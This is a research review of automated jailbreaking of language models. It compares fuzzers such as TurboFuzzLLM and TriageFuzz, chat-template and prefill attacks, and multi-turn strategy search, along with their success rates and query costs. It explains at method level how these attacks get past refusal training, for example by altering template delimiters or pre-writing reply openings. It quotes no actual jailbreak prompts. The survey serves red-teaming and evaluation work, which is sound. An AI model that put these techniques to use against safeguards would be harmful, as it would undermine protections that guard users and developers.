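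The two tests suggest that the operators can partly replace one another. The fuzzer needs a mixture, but no single operator is essential. Crossover and expand ranked above shorten and rephrase in both tests. This may be because longer templates work better, which would fit the findings that length can weaken refusal, but neither version of the paper separates the effect of length from that of content.

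#### The choice of seeds

The largest differences came from the starting templates. In the 2023 tests, 46 questions had resisted every human-written template on Llama-2-7B. Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer on these questions with four sets of seeds and a limit of 500 queries per question:

| Seeds | Questions answered, of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 77 templates | 43 | 178 |
| The 30 that had worked on some question | 45 | 106 |
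| The five best | 46 | 22 |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

Starting from the five best templates reduced the average number of queries to about an eighth. This is consistent with how selection works in the single-question mode, where a fuzzer that cycles through all 77 seeds spends most of its queries on weak ones, and the run ends before the selection rule can identify them.

Even the templates that had never worked led to answers for 21 questions. A failed template may still contain a useful idea, and rewriting can make it effective. Safety training against known jailbreaks may therefore leave a model open to versions that differ only in wording or setting.

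The seeds also limit what the fuzzer can discover. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share phrases and structure with the old ones, and that the method struggles to find new kinds of attack. A model that withstands the fuzzer has resisted variations on 77 known templates, but it may still be vulnerable to an attack unlike any of them.

To find the best seeds, the team first tried all 77 templates on 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries. Including these, the 46 hard questions took about 8,700 queries with the five best seeds, compared with about 8,200 when the fuzzer started from all 77. The ranking saves queries only if the tester needs it anyway or can reuse it for many more questions.

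## Reducing the number of queries a fuzzer needs

LLM-Fuzzer sent each target model 50,000 queries to find templates that worked across 100 questions. An outsider testing a commercial model can rarely send that many. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers limit how often a customer can call a model, charge for the calls and watch for abuse, so they can slow down or suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks. A developer testing its own model doesn't risk suspension, but it still pays for computing time and has to repeat the test for each release.

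Four fuzzers published between 2024 and 2026 are designed to use fewer queries: Papillon, JBFuzz, TurboFuzzLLM and TriageFuzz. Papillon, TurboFuzzLLM and TriageFuzz were each compared with several attacks, including GPTFuzzer, the 2023 version of LLM-Fuzzer.

### Four ways to measure efficiency

Papers on fuzzing use "efficiency" for at least four quantities: queries per success, tokens, running time, and the success rate within a fixed budget. A method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a many-shot prompt with 205 demonstrations is a single query but nearly 70,000 tokens long.

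The cost of an attack depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of queries. According to *Papillon* (2024), reaching a 30% success rate on ten questions to GPT-4 cost about $22.55 with GPTFuzzer and $11.78 with PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack. GPTFuzzer needed about half as many queries, but its prompts were nearly eight times as long.

"Queries per success" can either include or exclude queries on questions the attack never solved. Papillon's developers exclude them, which can make a weak attack look efficient because it solves only easy questions. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN averaged one query per solved question but succeeded on only 4% of questions.

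Failures can be added back in. Let $\bar q$ be the average number of queries on solved questions, $s$ the success rate and $B$ the budget per question. If every failure uses the whole budget, the total number of queries per success is

$$Q = \bar q + B\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

With the paper's budget of 100 queries per question, the results on GPT-4 become:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per success, failures left out | Queries per success, failures included |
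|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTFuzzer | 22% | 19.6 | 374 |
| Papillon | 80% | 27.2 | 52 |

Papillon looks worse than GPTFuzzer on the published average and about seven times better once failures count.

The same correction helps when counting tokens. Papillon limits the length of its templates, and shorter templates use fewer tokens per query but fail more often. On GPT-4, it uses roughly 10,400 template tokens per success with a limit of 200 tokens, 5,700 with a limit of 100, and 11,000 with a limit of 50. The 100-token limit needs the fewest tokens per success because its success rate, 78%, is almost as high as with 200 tokens, while at 50 tokens the rate drops to 36%.

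A fixed query budget can apply to each question or to a whole set of questions. Papillon and TriageFuzz give every question its own budget, while TurboFuzzLLM shares 4,000 queries among 200 questions. Sharing helps the attacker because queries left over from easy questions can go to hard ones.

### Better starting points

GPTFuzzer starts from 77 templates that people had posted online, where developers could find them and train against them. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) describes a template that worked on an older GPT-3.5 model but failed on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Gohil had ChatGPT write new seed templates on themes that earlier research had found most effective.

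Papillon starts with no seeds. In its opening phase, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes fictional scenarios for each harmful question, and the fuzzer tries up to ten per question. Scenarios that work go into a pool of templates. Each unsolved question then gets up to 90 more attempts, some with new scenarios and some with templates from the pool, adapted to the question. The fuzzer picks templates with MCTS-Explore, the same rule LLM-Fuzzer uses.

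Even with an empty pool, the search starts with some human knowledge, because people wrote the instructions that tell GPT-3.5 Turbo what kind of scenario to produce. Some of what used to be in the seeds is now in the mutation operators.

Papillon's ablation suggests that reusing successful templates helps. On GPT-4, the attack's success rate was 34% with one scenario-writing operator and 46% with two. Adding the operator that adapts successful templates raised the rate to 80%. The benefit of the opening phase is less certain, since leaving it out lowered the rate by only six percentage points.

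The paper selects its questions from AdvBench but doesn't give their number. Every success rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions. A six-point difference would then be three questions, and the standard error of an 80% rate would be nearly six points. The results also vary between runs. On Gemini Pro, success fell from 82% with a budget of 100 queries to 68% with 150, although extra attempts within one run can only add successes.

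JBFuzz depends even more on its starting templates. When a mutated template works, the published algorithm raises the weight of the seed it came from but doesn't add the new template to the pool. Every prompt is therefore one mutation away from an original seed, and successful changes cannot accumulate as they do in GPTFuzzer.

Gohil reports an average of about seven queries per question, which is hard to explain unless the seeds already work or nearly work. The algorithm also draws a question at random in each round and does not remove those already answered. If the program works exactly as described, covering 100 questions would take about 519 draws, or more than five queries per question, even if every attempt succeeded.

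In the GPTFuzzer experiments, starting from only the five best seeds cut the average number of queries to about an eighth. No later system has shown a clear reduction of that size from a better search algorithm alone.

### Faster mutation and judging

GPTFuzzer calls a language model to rewrite each template. JBFuzz instead has a probability $p$ of replacing each word with a synonym. A high $p$ can turn the template into nonsense, while a low one produces little variety. Synonym replacement produced about 389 mutated templates per second on an ordinary computer, compared with 0.84 using a language model.

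The 460-fold speed-up in mutation reduces JBFuzz's running time by only around 12%, and it doesn't reduce the number of queries. JBFuzz takes about 60 seconds and seven queries per question, or 8.6 seconds per query, and spends 94% of that time waiting for the target's answer. A language-model rewrite would add about 1.2 seconds per query.

The faster judge probably saves more time, since Gohil says a language model takes several seconds to evaluate a response. JBFuzz converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier compares it with 7,700 labelled examples. Gohil found this 16 times faster than using GPT-4o as the judge, and slightly more accurate.

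But the classifier receives only the response, so it can detect harmful text but not whether the text answers the attacker's question. Gohil also says he did not assess how useful the answers were. A vague or irrelevant answer could therefore end the search for that question and count as a success.

Papillon's two-level judge is meant to prevent this at a moderate cost. A small classifier first checks each response for harmful content. Only the responses it flags go to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores them from 1 to 10 for how fully they answer the question. The fuzzer accepts responses that score 8 or higher. GPT-4 evaluates the final results separately.

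This separate evaluation shows that a lenient judge can lower a fuzzer's success rate. Papillon succeeded on GPT-4 40% of the time with the small classifier alone and 80% with both levels, while the average number of queries hardly changed. The classifier probably accepted harmful but irrelevant answers, so the fuzzer stopped too soon and the final evaluation rejected those answers. If the same lenient judge had also scored the results, it would have counted them as successes and overstated the attack's success rate.

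### Abandoning weak templates early

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TurboFuzzLLM* that GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every question, even when the template is plainly failing. With 200 questions and a budget of 4,000 queries, it can test only about 20 templates.

TurboFuzzLLM, which the team developed at Amazon Web Services, goes through the questions in random order and drops a template once a tenth of them have failed in a row. With 200 questions, a useless template costs 20 queries instead of 200. The risk is that the fuzzer discards a template that would have worked on later questions. If a template works on a share $s$ of the questions, the chance that its first 20 attempts all fail is about

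$$(1-s)^{20}$$

The chance that the rule discards a template is 36% if the template works on 5% of questions, 12% if it works on 10%, and 1% if it works on 20%. The rule therefore mostly discards weak templates, and the fuzzer can return to a discarded one later.

The other changes affect what the fuzzer tries next. Five new mutation operators join GPTFuzzer's five. One of them works out how a successful template differs from its original seed and applies the same changes to another template. The fuzzer also learns which operators suit which seeds, using a method called Q-learning. It keeps a value $V(o, m)$ for each original seed $o$ and operator $m$, and updates it after every attempt:

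$$V(o,m) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(o,m) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{m'} V(o,m')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the new template's success rate, $\alpha = 0.4$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and $\gamma = 0.1$ adds a small bonus for seeds on which some operator has worked well. If an operator has a value of 0.1, the best operator for that seed has 0.3, and the new template succeeds on half its questions, the value rises to $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times (0.5 + 0.03) \approx 0.27$. The fuzzer is more likely to choose operators with higher values, though it still makes some choices at random.

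Goel and colleagues compared the two fuzzers on 200 HarmBench questions, with the same judge, the same rewriting model and 4,000 queries per target:

| Target | GPTFuzzer success | TurboFuzzLLM success | GPTFuzzer queries per success | TurboFuzzLLM queries per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 100% | 60.3 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
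| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |

Goel and colleagues summarise this as needing about a third of the queries. But when a fuzzer uses up its budget, queries per success is the budget divided by the number of successes, so on GPT-4o the two measures reflect the same improvement. Where both fuzzers solved every question, TurboFuzzLLM used 9% fewer queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47% fewer on Gemma 7B.

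The budget also limited GPTFuzzer. It allowed an average of 20 queries per question, whereas Yu and colleagues had allowed up to 500. With five times as many queries, GPTFuzzer's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 28% to 69%. TurboFuzzLLM still did clearly better with the larger budget, solving every question.

In the ablation on GPT-4o, removing the early exit lowered the success rate the most, from 98% to 31%. Removing the new operators lowered it to 54%, and removing the new selection methods lowered it to 76%.

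That last figure probably overstates the contribution of the early exit. TurboFuzzLLM begins with a warm-up that tries the original templates on all the questions. If these are GPTFuzzer's 77 templates, then without an early exit the warm-up would use up the whole budget and the fuzzer would never mutate anything. With the warm-up removed, TurboFuzzLLM reached 93% with the early exit and 42% without it. In that comparison the early exit adds about 51 points, which still makes it the most valuable change.

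A tester can also reuse TurboFuzzLLM's templates, which saves queries later. The best template for GPT-4o worked on 69% of 100 new questions from JailbreakBench, another public test set, without further search, and the best five together worked on 92%. Papillon can adapt old templates, but TriageFuzz searches from scratch for every question.

### Learning from refusals

These three fuzzers get little information from a failed attempt because they have nothing like the code coverage that guides American Fuzzy Lop. Chen, Meng and colleagues developed TriageFuzz, which looks for a comparable sign of progress in a second language model.

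This surrogate model, Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiments, runs on the tester's own computer. The researchers train a simple classifier on its activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For any new prompt $i$, the classifier gives a refusal score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. If a round of attempts on the target fails, the fuzzer divides the next round's mutations among the failed prompts in proportion to

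$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the fuzzer favours prompts with low scores. With $\tau = 0.25$, prompts scoring 0.9 and 0.4 would get weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. Of ten new variants, about one would come from the first prompt and nine from the second.

The surrogate also helps the fuzzer decide which part of a prompt to change. The researchers switch off its attention heads one at a time to find the head that most affects how the model represents harmful prompts. They then measure how much attention that head gives to each token. In their examples, a few tokens get most of the attention. A language model groups these tokens into one to three phrases and rewrites mainly those phrases.

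This can only work if the surrogate and the target tend to refuse the same things. Chen, Meng and colleagues found that refusal scores from different models ranked prompts similarly, with correlations often near 0.90. But the test set mixed harmful and harmless prompts, and the rankings of any models that distinguish the two will partly agree. If the two groups were equal in size and the models agreed only on which prompts were harmful, the correlation would already be 0.75. The fuzzer depends on models agreeing about which of two harmful prompts is closer to being accepted, and the result is weaker evidence of that.

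The ablation is more direct evidence. On three open models, randomly choosing which words to change gave lower success rates at 10 to 25 queries than choosing them by the surrogate's scores. Replacing the surrogate with a Qwen or Mistral model usually changed the results by only two to four points. The random version differed only in where it made changes, so the test doesn't show how much the weighting of failed prompts contributes.

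With 25 queries per question, TriageFuzz succeeded on 84% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, compared with 61.5% for PAIR, the best of the other attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached 80.5%, compared with 28% for PAIR. On the open model Gemma 7B, it reached 90% within 18 queries, while the best alternative needed 62. The paper's claim of more than 70% fewer queries comes from this last comparison.

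Some of the saving comes from moving work from the target to the tester's computer, which has to run the surrogate. Chen, Meng and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation. The tradeoff suits a tester with a graphics processor and a limited API account better than a developer who can query its own model freely. Papillon and TriageFuzz remained fairly effective against several common input filters.

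### Better search or easier tests?

The four systems differ in almost everything that affects a success rate:

| | Papillon | JBFuzz | TurboFuzzLLM | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | Four 7B open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro | Llama 2 and 3.1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2B and 7B | Six open models of 3–9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
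| **Questions** | AdvBench selection, apparently 50 | 100 from public datasets | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench |
| **Budget** | 100 queries per question | 1,000 queries or 3 hours for the set (12 hours for R1) | 4,000 queries for the set | 100 queries per question; 25 for commercial models |
| **Judge** | Two-level judge during the search, GPT-4 afterwards | Classifier that sees only the response | HarmBench's classifier | MD-Judge, a safety classifier |
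| **Success rate** | 58–100% | 99% on average | 98–100% | 80.5–96% at 25 queries |
| **Tested separately** | Operators, opening phase, judge, budget, prompt length | Selection rule, share of words replaced, judge | Operators, selection, early exit, warm-up, budget | Choice of words to change, surrogate, rewriting model |

The same attack gets very different success rates in different papers, so ranking the systems by their headline rates would be a mistake. TAP, which extends PAIR with a branching search, succeeded on 2% of questions to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Papillon's tests, but on 43.7% in the HarmBench figures that Goel and colleagues cite for the same version. GPTFuzzer succeeded on every question on Gemma 7B in Goel and colleagues' comparison, but on only 36.5% at 25 queries per question in TriageFuzz's, although both used HarmBench.

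The comparisons within each paper are fairer, but they depend on which baselines the paper includes. Chen, Meng and colleagues compare TriageFuzz with PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN and a gradient-based attack, all from 2023. They cite JBFuzz and TurboFuzzLLM but don't include them in this comparison, so their results don't show that TriageFuzz needs fewer queries than the fuzzers that came just before it.

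TurboFuzzLLM provides the best evidence of progress in search, because its comparison with GPTFuzzer holds the judge, questions and rewriting model constant. Most of its improvement comes from dropping bad templates sooner and using a wider set of operators, with less coming from better selection. JBFuzz's 99% success rate is much weaker evidence, because its new seeds may account for most of the success and its judge may have accepted answers that a stricter one would reject.

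A fuzzer's results can depend as much on the target model as on the method. TurboFuzzLLM solved 98% of questions on GPT-4o within its usual query limit but only 80% on the older June 2023 version of GPT-4, where reaching 100% took about 8,000 queries. Papillon succeeded every time on Llama-2-70B, with an average of seven queries. On the newer Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded 64% of the time and averaged about 87 queries per success, counting queries spent on failures. The same attack's average across many models can therefore rise or fall depending on which models are included.

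The newest model attacked in the four papers is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, so their query counts describe older models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla et al., 2026) suggests that known jailbreaks can still be effective without mutation. Its method learns by trial and error which existing jailbreak works best on a given model, and the paper reports average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open-weight models that it describes as state of the art. To show that its mutations help, a new fuzzer should therefore have to beat well-chosen known prompts, given the same number of queries.

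## Attacks aimed at one feature, and how a strategy is chosen

The fuzzers described so far mutate whole prompts and keep the ones that work. Other researchers build an attack around a single feature. This can be a trait that a class of jailbreaks shares, such as a role-play scenario, or a property of the target model or its interface, such as a long context window or an option to write the start of the model's reply.

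Developers can train a model to resist role-play jailbreaks with little harm to ordinary users. But customers want long context windows and a model that remembers the conversation, so removing either makes the product worse.

### Traits of the prompt

*FuzzLLM* (2023) presents an early fuzzer built around traits of the prompt. It sorts known jailbreaks into three base classes. Role-play prompts set up a fictional scene, output-constraint prompts limit the form of the answer, and privilege-escalation prompts push the model to drop its restrictions.

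The program builds each prompt from three parts. The template gives the class its structure and has slots for the other two. The constraint expresses the feature that makes the class work, and the question is the harmful request. Because the parts are separate, a tester can change the constraint alone. The developers used 24 questions from eight prohibited areas and had ChatGPT rephrase the templates for variety.

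To combine classes, they joined the templates so that each kept its own constraint slot but all shared one question. Three base classes give $2^3 - 1 = 7$ combinations: three single classes, three pairs and one triple. The program then fills the slots in many ways and sends the resulting prompts to the target. Unlike LLM-Fuzzer, it doesn't use the target's answers to choose later prompts.

The developers tested each combination with 300 prompts and averaged three random draws. These are the success rates on four of their eight models, in per cent:

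| Combination | LongChat-7B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role play | 93.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| Output constraint | 59.4 | 53.0 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Privilege escalation | 55.0 | 63.7 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Role play + output | 80.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 38.3 |
| Role play + privilege | 79.0 | 87.7 | 22.7 | 13.4 |
| Output + privilege | 64.0 | 83.3 | 21.3 | 9.1 |
| All three | 76.7 | 89.7 | 26.3 | 17.7 |

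Prompts that combined role play with output constraints succeeded 38.3% of the time on GPT-4. If the two traits had worked independently, and a combined prompt had succeeded whenever either would have succeeded alone, the rate would have been about 11.5%, so the traits reinforced each other. But adding privilege escalation cut the rate by more than half, and on LongChat role play alone succeeded more often than any combination.

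The judge, another language model, mislabelled about 4% of responses in a manual check. GPT-4's success rates for the single classes are barely higher than that, so many of those successes may be labelling errors. The 38.3% rate is too high for such errors to explain. All of these models are from 2023, so the figures are now useful mainly as evidence of how traits interact.

### Properties of the target

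The table lists four properties of a target that researchers have built attacks around:

| Property | Why it opens a gap | Who has the access |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | It has room for hundreds of demonstrations, as in many-shot jailbreaking | Anyone who can submit an invented history |
| Chat template | The model may have learned to refuse mainly within one format | Anyone running an open model, and some API customers |
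| Memory over several turns | An attacker can spread a harmful aim over messages that look harmless | Any user of a chat product |
| Pre-written reply opening | It skips the point at which the model usually refuses | Anyone running an open model, and customers of APIs that offer the option |

#### Chat templates

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) targets the chat template, the format that joins messages into a single text. Its fuzzer alters five elements of the template without changing the wording of the harmful question: the system message with its standing instructions, the user and assistant messages, the role labels, the delimiters between parts, and the hint that opens the assistant's turn.

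Developers usually fine-tune a model on one template, so its refusals may depend partly on that format. The results on Llama-2-7B fit this explanation. With the default template, the model answered none of the 520 AdvBench requests. When the fuzzer changed only the delimiters, which mean nothing to a human reader, its best template got harmful answers to 55%. When it could change all five elements, its best template reached 96%. Shen and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future work.

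Across twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the best template for each model succeeded on 90.5% of requests on average. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by only about 1%. An earlier attack that removed or replaced the whole template reduced accuracy by more than 9.5% on average and often made the model repeat meaningless text. Small changes to the template therefore leave the attacker with a more capable model.

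The paper's headline figure is higher, at 98.2%, because a request counts as answered if any of the five best templates works. In a manual check, the fuzzer's rule-based judge wrongly flagged 8% of harmless responses. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of five harmless responses to the same request about 34% of the time ($1 - 0.92^5$). This problem affects the figure for the single best template less.

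Given 50 requests for Llama-2-7B and up to 50 queries per request, TemplateFuzz succeeded on 45 requests, TurboFuzzLLM on 20 and GPTFuzzer on 8. Including the queries spent on failed requests, they used about 15, 100 and 272 queries per success, respectively. The comparison is uneven because TemplateFuzz could edit a part of the input that the other two could not.

Customers of commercial models usually can't edit the template, so Shen and colleagues imitated altered templates inside ordinary prompts. They tested five such models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best imitation for each model succeeded on 40–100% of 100 requests, with an average of 63%. Because the real template stayed in place, this test shows a weakness in how models handle template-like text from a user, which is different from the weakness in the open models.

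#### Several turns

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-JailBench* that many safeguards work best when the harmful intent is explicit and confined to one message. An attack that builds gradually over a conversation avoids both conditions. The attacker needs no special access. Unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, the conversation history is genuine, because the target model wrote its own replies.

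Multi-turn attacks reportedly succeed far more often than single prompts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single prompts. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people holding multi-turn conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single prompts had single-digit success rates against strong defences.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the model's memory. An attacker with five turns gets five queries and can learn from each answer, and the comparison in *M2S* also compares people with programs. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) addresses the first problem by adjusting the single-prompt attacks to make about as many queries to the target as the conversations do. *MultiBreak* (2026) uses the same harmful aims for both kinds of attack and still finds that conversations expose more weaknesses, though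 it counts each conversation as one attempt, however many messages it has.

Another useful test is to convert a successful multi-turn conversation into a single prompt. If the prompt works as well, the content matters more than the turns. *M2S* does this and reports that its prompts close much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so at least some of the multi-turn advantage probably comes from the content.

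#### Pre-written reply openings

Some interfaces let the user write the first words of the model's reply, which helps when a program needs an answer in a fixed format. This is called prefilling. If the user supplies the first $k$ tokens $\hat y_{1:k}$, the model starts at the next one:

$$y_{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{1:k})$$

Safety training makes refusal very likely right after a harmful request, so the least probable tokens in a harmful answer tend to come at its beginning. If a hypothetical model starts to comply with probability 0.001 and then finishes the answer with probability 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0005. If the attacker supplies the start, the probability rises to 0.5.

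Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. They wrote five versions of each kind for every request and counted an attempt as a success only if two judges agreed. They also sent each request 115 times with no opening, to match the $23 \times 5$ attempts of the attack.

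This baseline was important because DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests with no opening at all. A study in which each question was asked only once would have attributed much of that success to the attack. The openings made a much clearer difference on other models. Among six large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. With every opening available, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all six. Larger models in the same family were generally no safer.

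Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, resisted best but still gave harmful answers to 75% of the requests when the attacker could try every strategy. Openings placed in the reasoning stage of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 25% of the time, but other placements worked almost every time. Several reasoning models wrote harmful details in their reasoning and then refused the request. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because someone running the model locally can read the reasoning.

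Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for where in the network refusal fails. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the end of the prompt and scores the request's harmfulness from 0 to 1. On four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, a short opening cut the refusal rate to 0–5%. The prompts that the models then complied with had average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as the scores of prompts they refused without the attack.

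The attack could not have changed those scores, because the model processes the prompt before the reply. The model had a strong internal signal of harm, but this did not lead to refusal. To find where the signal could restore refusal, Kwon added it back to the activations at different points in the opening stretch of the reply. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding it to the first half of that stretch restored refusal in 42% of cases, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half restored refusal in only 6% of cases, even at double strength.

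Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the pre-written words. In a model with no safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere had no effect. The attack therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. Like in-context learning, that tendency helps make language models useful, so developers can't simply train it away.

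Most of the detailed experiments used one very small model, and Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. But the basic effect also appeared in larger models. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in a model with 7 billion weights, and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

### Ways to choose what to try next

An attacker with several traits and properties to exploit has to decide which to try and in what order. The simplest method is to work through a fixed list. Struppek and colleagues tried all 115 openings on all 179 requests, or 20,585 queries per model. Testing every strategy on the same requests makes the results easy to compare. That many queries may be acceptable on one's own hardware, but not on a commercial account with a query limit.

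Choosing a strategy at random requires no ranking and works with any number of attempts. It is also the natural control for more sophisticated methods, because a search that can't beat it has learned nothing useful about which strategy to choose.

A bandit method, named after slot machines (one-armed bandits), balances trying new options against reusing successful ones, as LLM-Fuzzer's UCT score does for templates in a tree. TemplateFuzz chooses its mutation rules with a simpler method, roulette-wheel selection, which gives rule $i$ a weight $w_i$ based on past results and picks it with probability

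$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Three rules with weights 3, 1 and 1 have selection probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The lower-weight rules can still be selected, so they can recover from an unlucky start.

These methods become impractical when strategies can be combined and each combination counts as a separate option. For example, suppose there are ten harmless strategies for getting a clearer explanation from a model, such as asking for an example, a diagram or a shorter answer. Since each can be on or off, there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ non-empty combinations, and a budget of 100 queries covers less than a tenth of them. That is enough to try all ten single strategies and all 45 pairs, but a search of only those will miss the best combination if it has four parts. With 20 strategies, there are more than a million combinations.

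#### Evolutionary search in Mastermind

Evolutionary search deals with this by building new combinations from good ones. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called Mastermind, which attacks through conversations of up to ten turns.

Mastermind first collects strategies by attacking an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 200 requests that are not in the test sets. When a conversation succeeds, a language model summarises the approach in general terms and stores the summary as a strategy. The system then groups similar strategies and merges the duplicates.

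With $N$ strategies in store, Mastermind represents a test as a binary vector $x \in \{0,1\}^N$, in which $x_k = 1$ means that strategy $k$ is active. For a target request $q$, it looks for

$$x^* = \underset{x \in \{0,1\}^N}{\arg\max}\; F(x; q)$$

To calculate $F$, one language model turns the active strategies into a plan, a second carries out the conversation, and a judge scores each of the target's replies from 1 to 10. $F$ is the highest of these scores. A single evaluation can take ten or more queries, because the conversation has several turns and the system may retry a turn if the target refuses.

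The search repeats these steps:

1. Start from combinations that worked on similar requests.
2. Select high-scoring combinations as parents.
3. Make a child by taking each position in the vector from either parent with equal probability.
4. Flip each position with a small probability $p_m$, which adds or removes a strategy.
5. Run the new conversation and record its score.

For example, two parents built from the ten harmless strategies could be 1100000000 and 0100100000. Both include strategy 2, so the child inherits it. The child has an even chance of inheriting strategy 1 from the first parent, and the same chance of inheriting strategy 5 from the second. If $p_m$ is 0.1, mutation then flips one position on average, and about 35% of children ($0.9^{10}$) have no flips.

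This saves queries only if a strategy that helps in one combination tends to help in others. The *FuzzLLM* results give reason to doubt this. On GPT-4, a search might have found the strong pair of role play and output constraint, added privilege escalation because it had helped role play elsewhere, and ended up with a much less effective attack. Scoring the new combination would reveal the drop, but it requires another test.

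Mastermind succeeded on 87% of HarmBench requests on average across 15 models. X-Teaming, the best of four other multi-turn attacks, reached 70%. The two most resistant targets were GPT-5, where Mastermind reached 60%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it reached 67%.

### Isolating what a strategy contributes

A high success rate for the whole system doesn't show which part produced it. Li and colleagues ran an ablation on GPT-5 with 50 requests. The model that writes the messages succeeded on 30% by itself. The rate rose to 46% with a planner, 56% with a component that monitors progress and revises the plan, and 66% with the stored strategies. The total gain of 36 points is convincing, but the last step is a difference of only five requests, which could be due to chance.

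In a second test, which varied the number of stored strategies, the effect was much larger, from about 36% with none to 66% with all of them. The two baselines without stored strategies differ by 20 points, perhaps because only one version could revise a failed plan. How much the stored strategies help therefore depends on what the system does without them. Li and colleagues also did not try picking stored strategies at random, so it is unclear how much the evolutionary search itself contributes.

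Shen and colleagues did include that control, running each method for 100 rounds on Llama-2-7B. The best template had a success rate of 74% with random selection, 83% with a genetic algorithm, and 96% with their own search. Guidance raised the success rate, but the mutation rules achieved most of it without guidance.

For a single strategy $k$, the contribution to a combination $x$ is the difference it makes when switched on:

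$$\Delta_k(x) = F(x \text{ with } k) - F(x \text{ without } k)$$

Its value depends on $x$. In the *FuzzLLM* results for GPT-4, the output constraint adds 33 percentage points to role play, 5 to privilege escalation and 4 to both together. Testers who removed the constraint only from the combination of all three would conclude that it hardly matters. They get a fairer estimate by measuring the difference in many combinations and averaging.

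#### Equal budgets

A fair comparison of strategies also needs equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn attacks first with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges per request, and then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. They also repeated the scoring with a stricter rule under which three judges had to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, in per cent:

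| Attack | Original settings | Equal budget | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. It uses one fixed strategy, gradual escalation, while X-Teaming plans a different strategy for each attempt. Crescendo's rate rose by five points when its budget shrank, which roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

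Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time. Changing how it writes the next message made the largest difference. Changing its rules for rewording a failed message and for deciding when to retry mattered less. In another test, they ran Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly with random variation and compared it with a pool of distinct strategies. Both eventually reached similar success rates, but Crescendo needed fewer runs. A large collection of named strategies may therefore add less than it appears to, if one good strategy already produces varied conversations.

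#### Held-out requests

The combination chosen by a search also needs a final test on new requests. Suppose a tester tries 100 combinations, all with a true success rate of 50%, each on the same number of requests, and reports the best. By luck alone, the winner will score about 68% with 50 requests per combination, or about 56% with 500. On new requests, either winner would score around 50%.

New requests from a different collection are a harder test still. On GPT-4o, Mastermind led Crescendo by 49 points on HarmBench but by only 13 on StrongREJECT, another public set. Mastermind's success rate was 93% on both, so its lead shrank because Crescendo did better on StrongREJECT.

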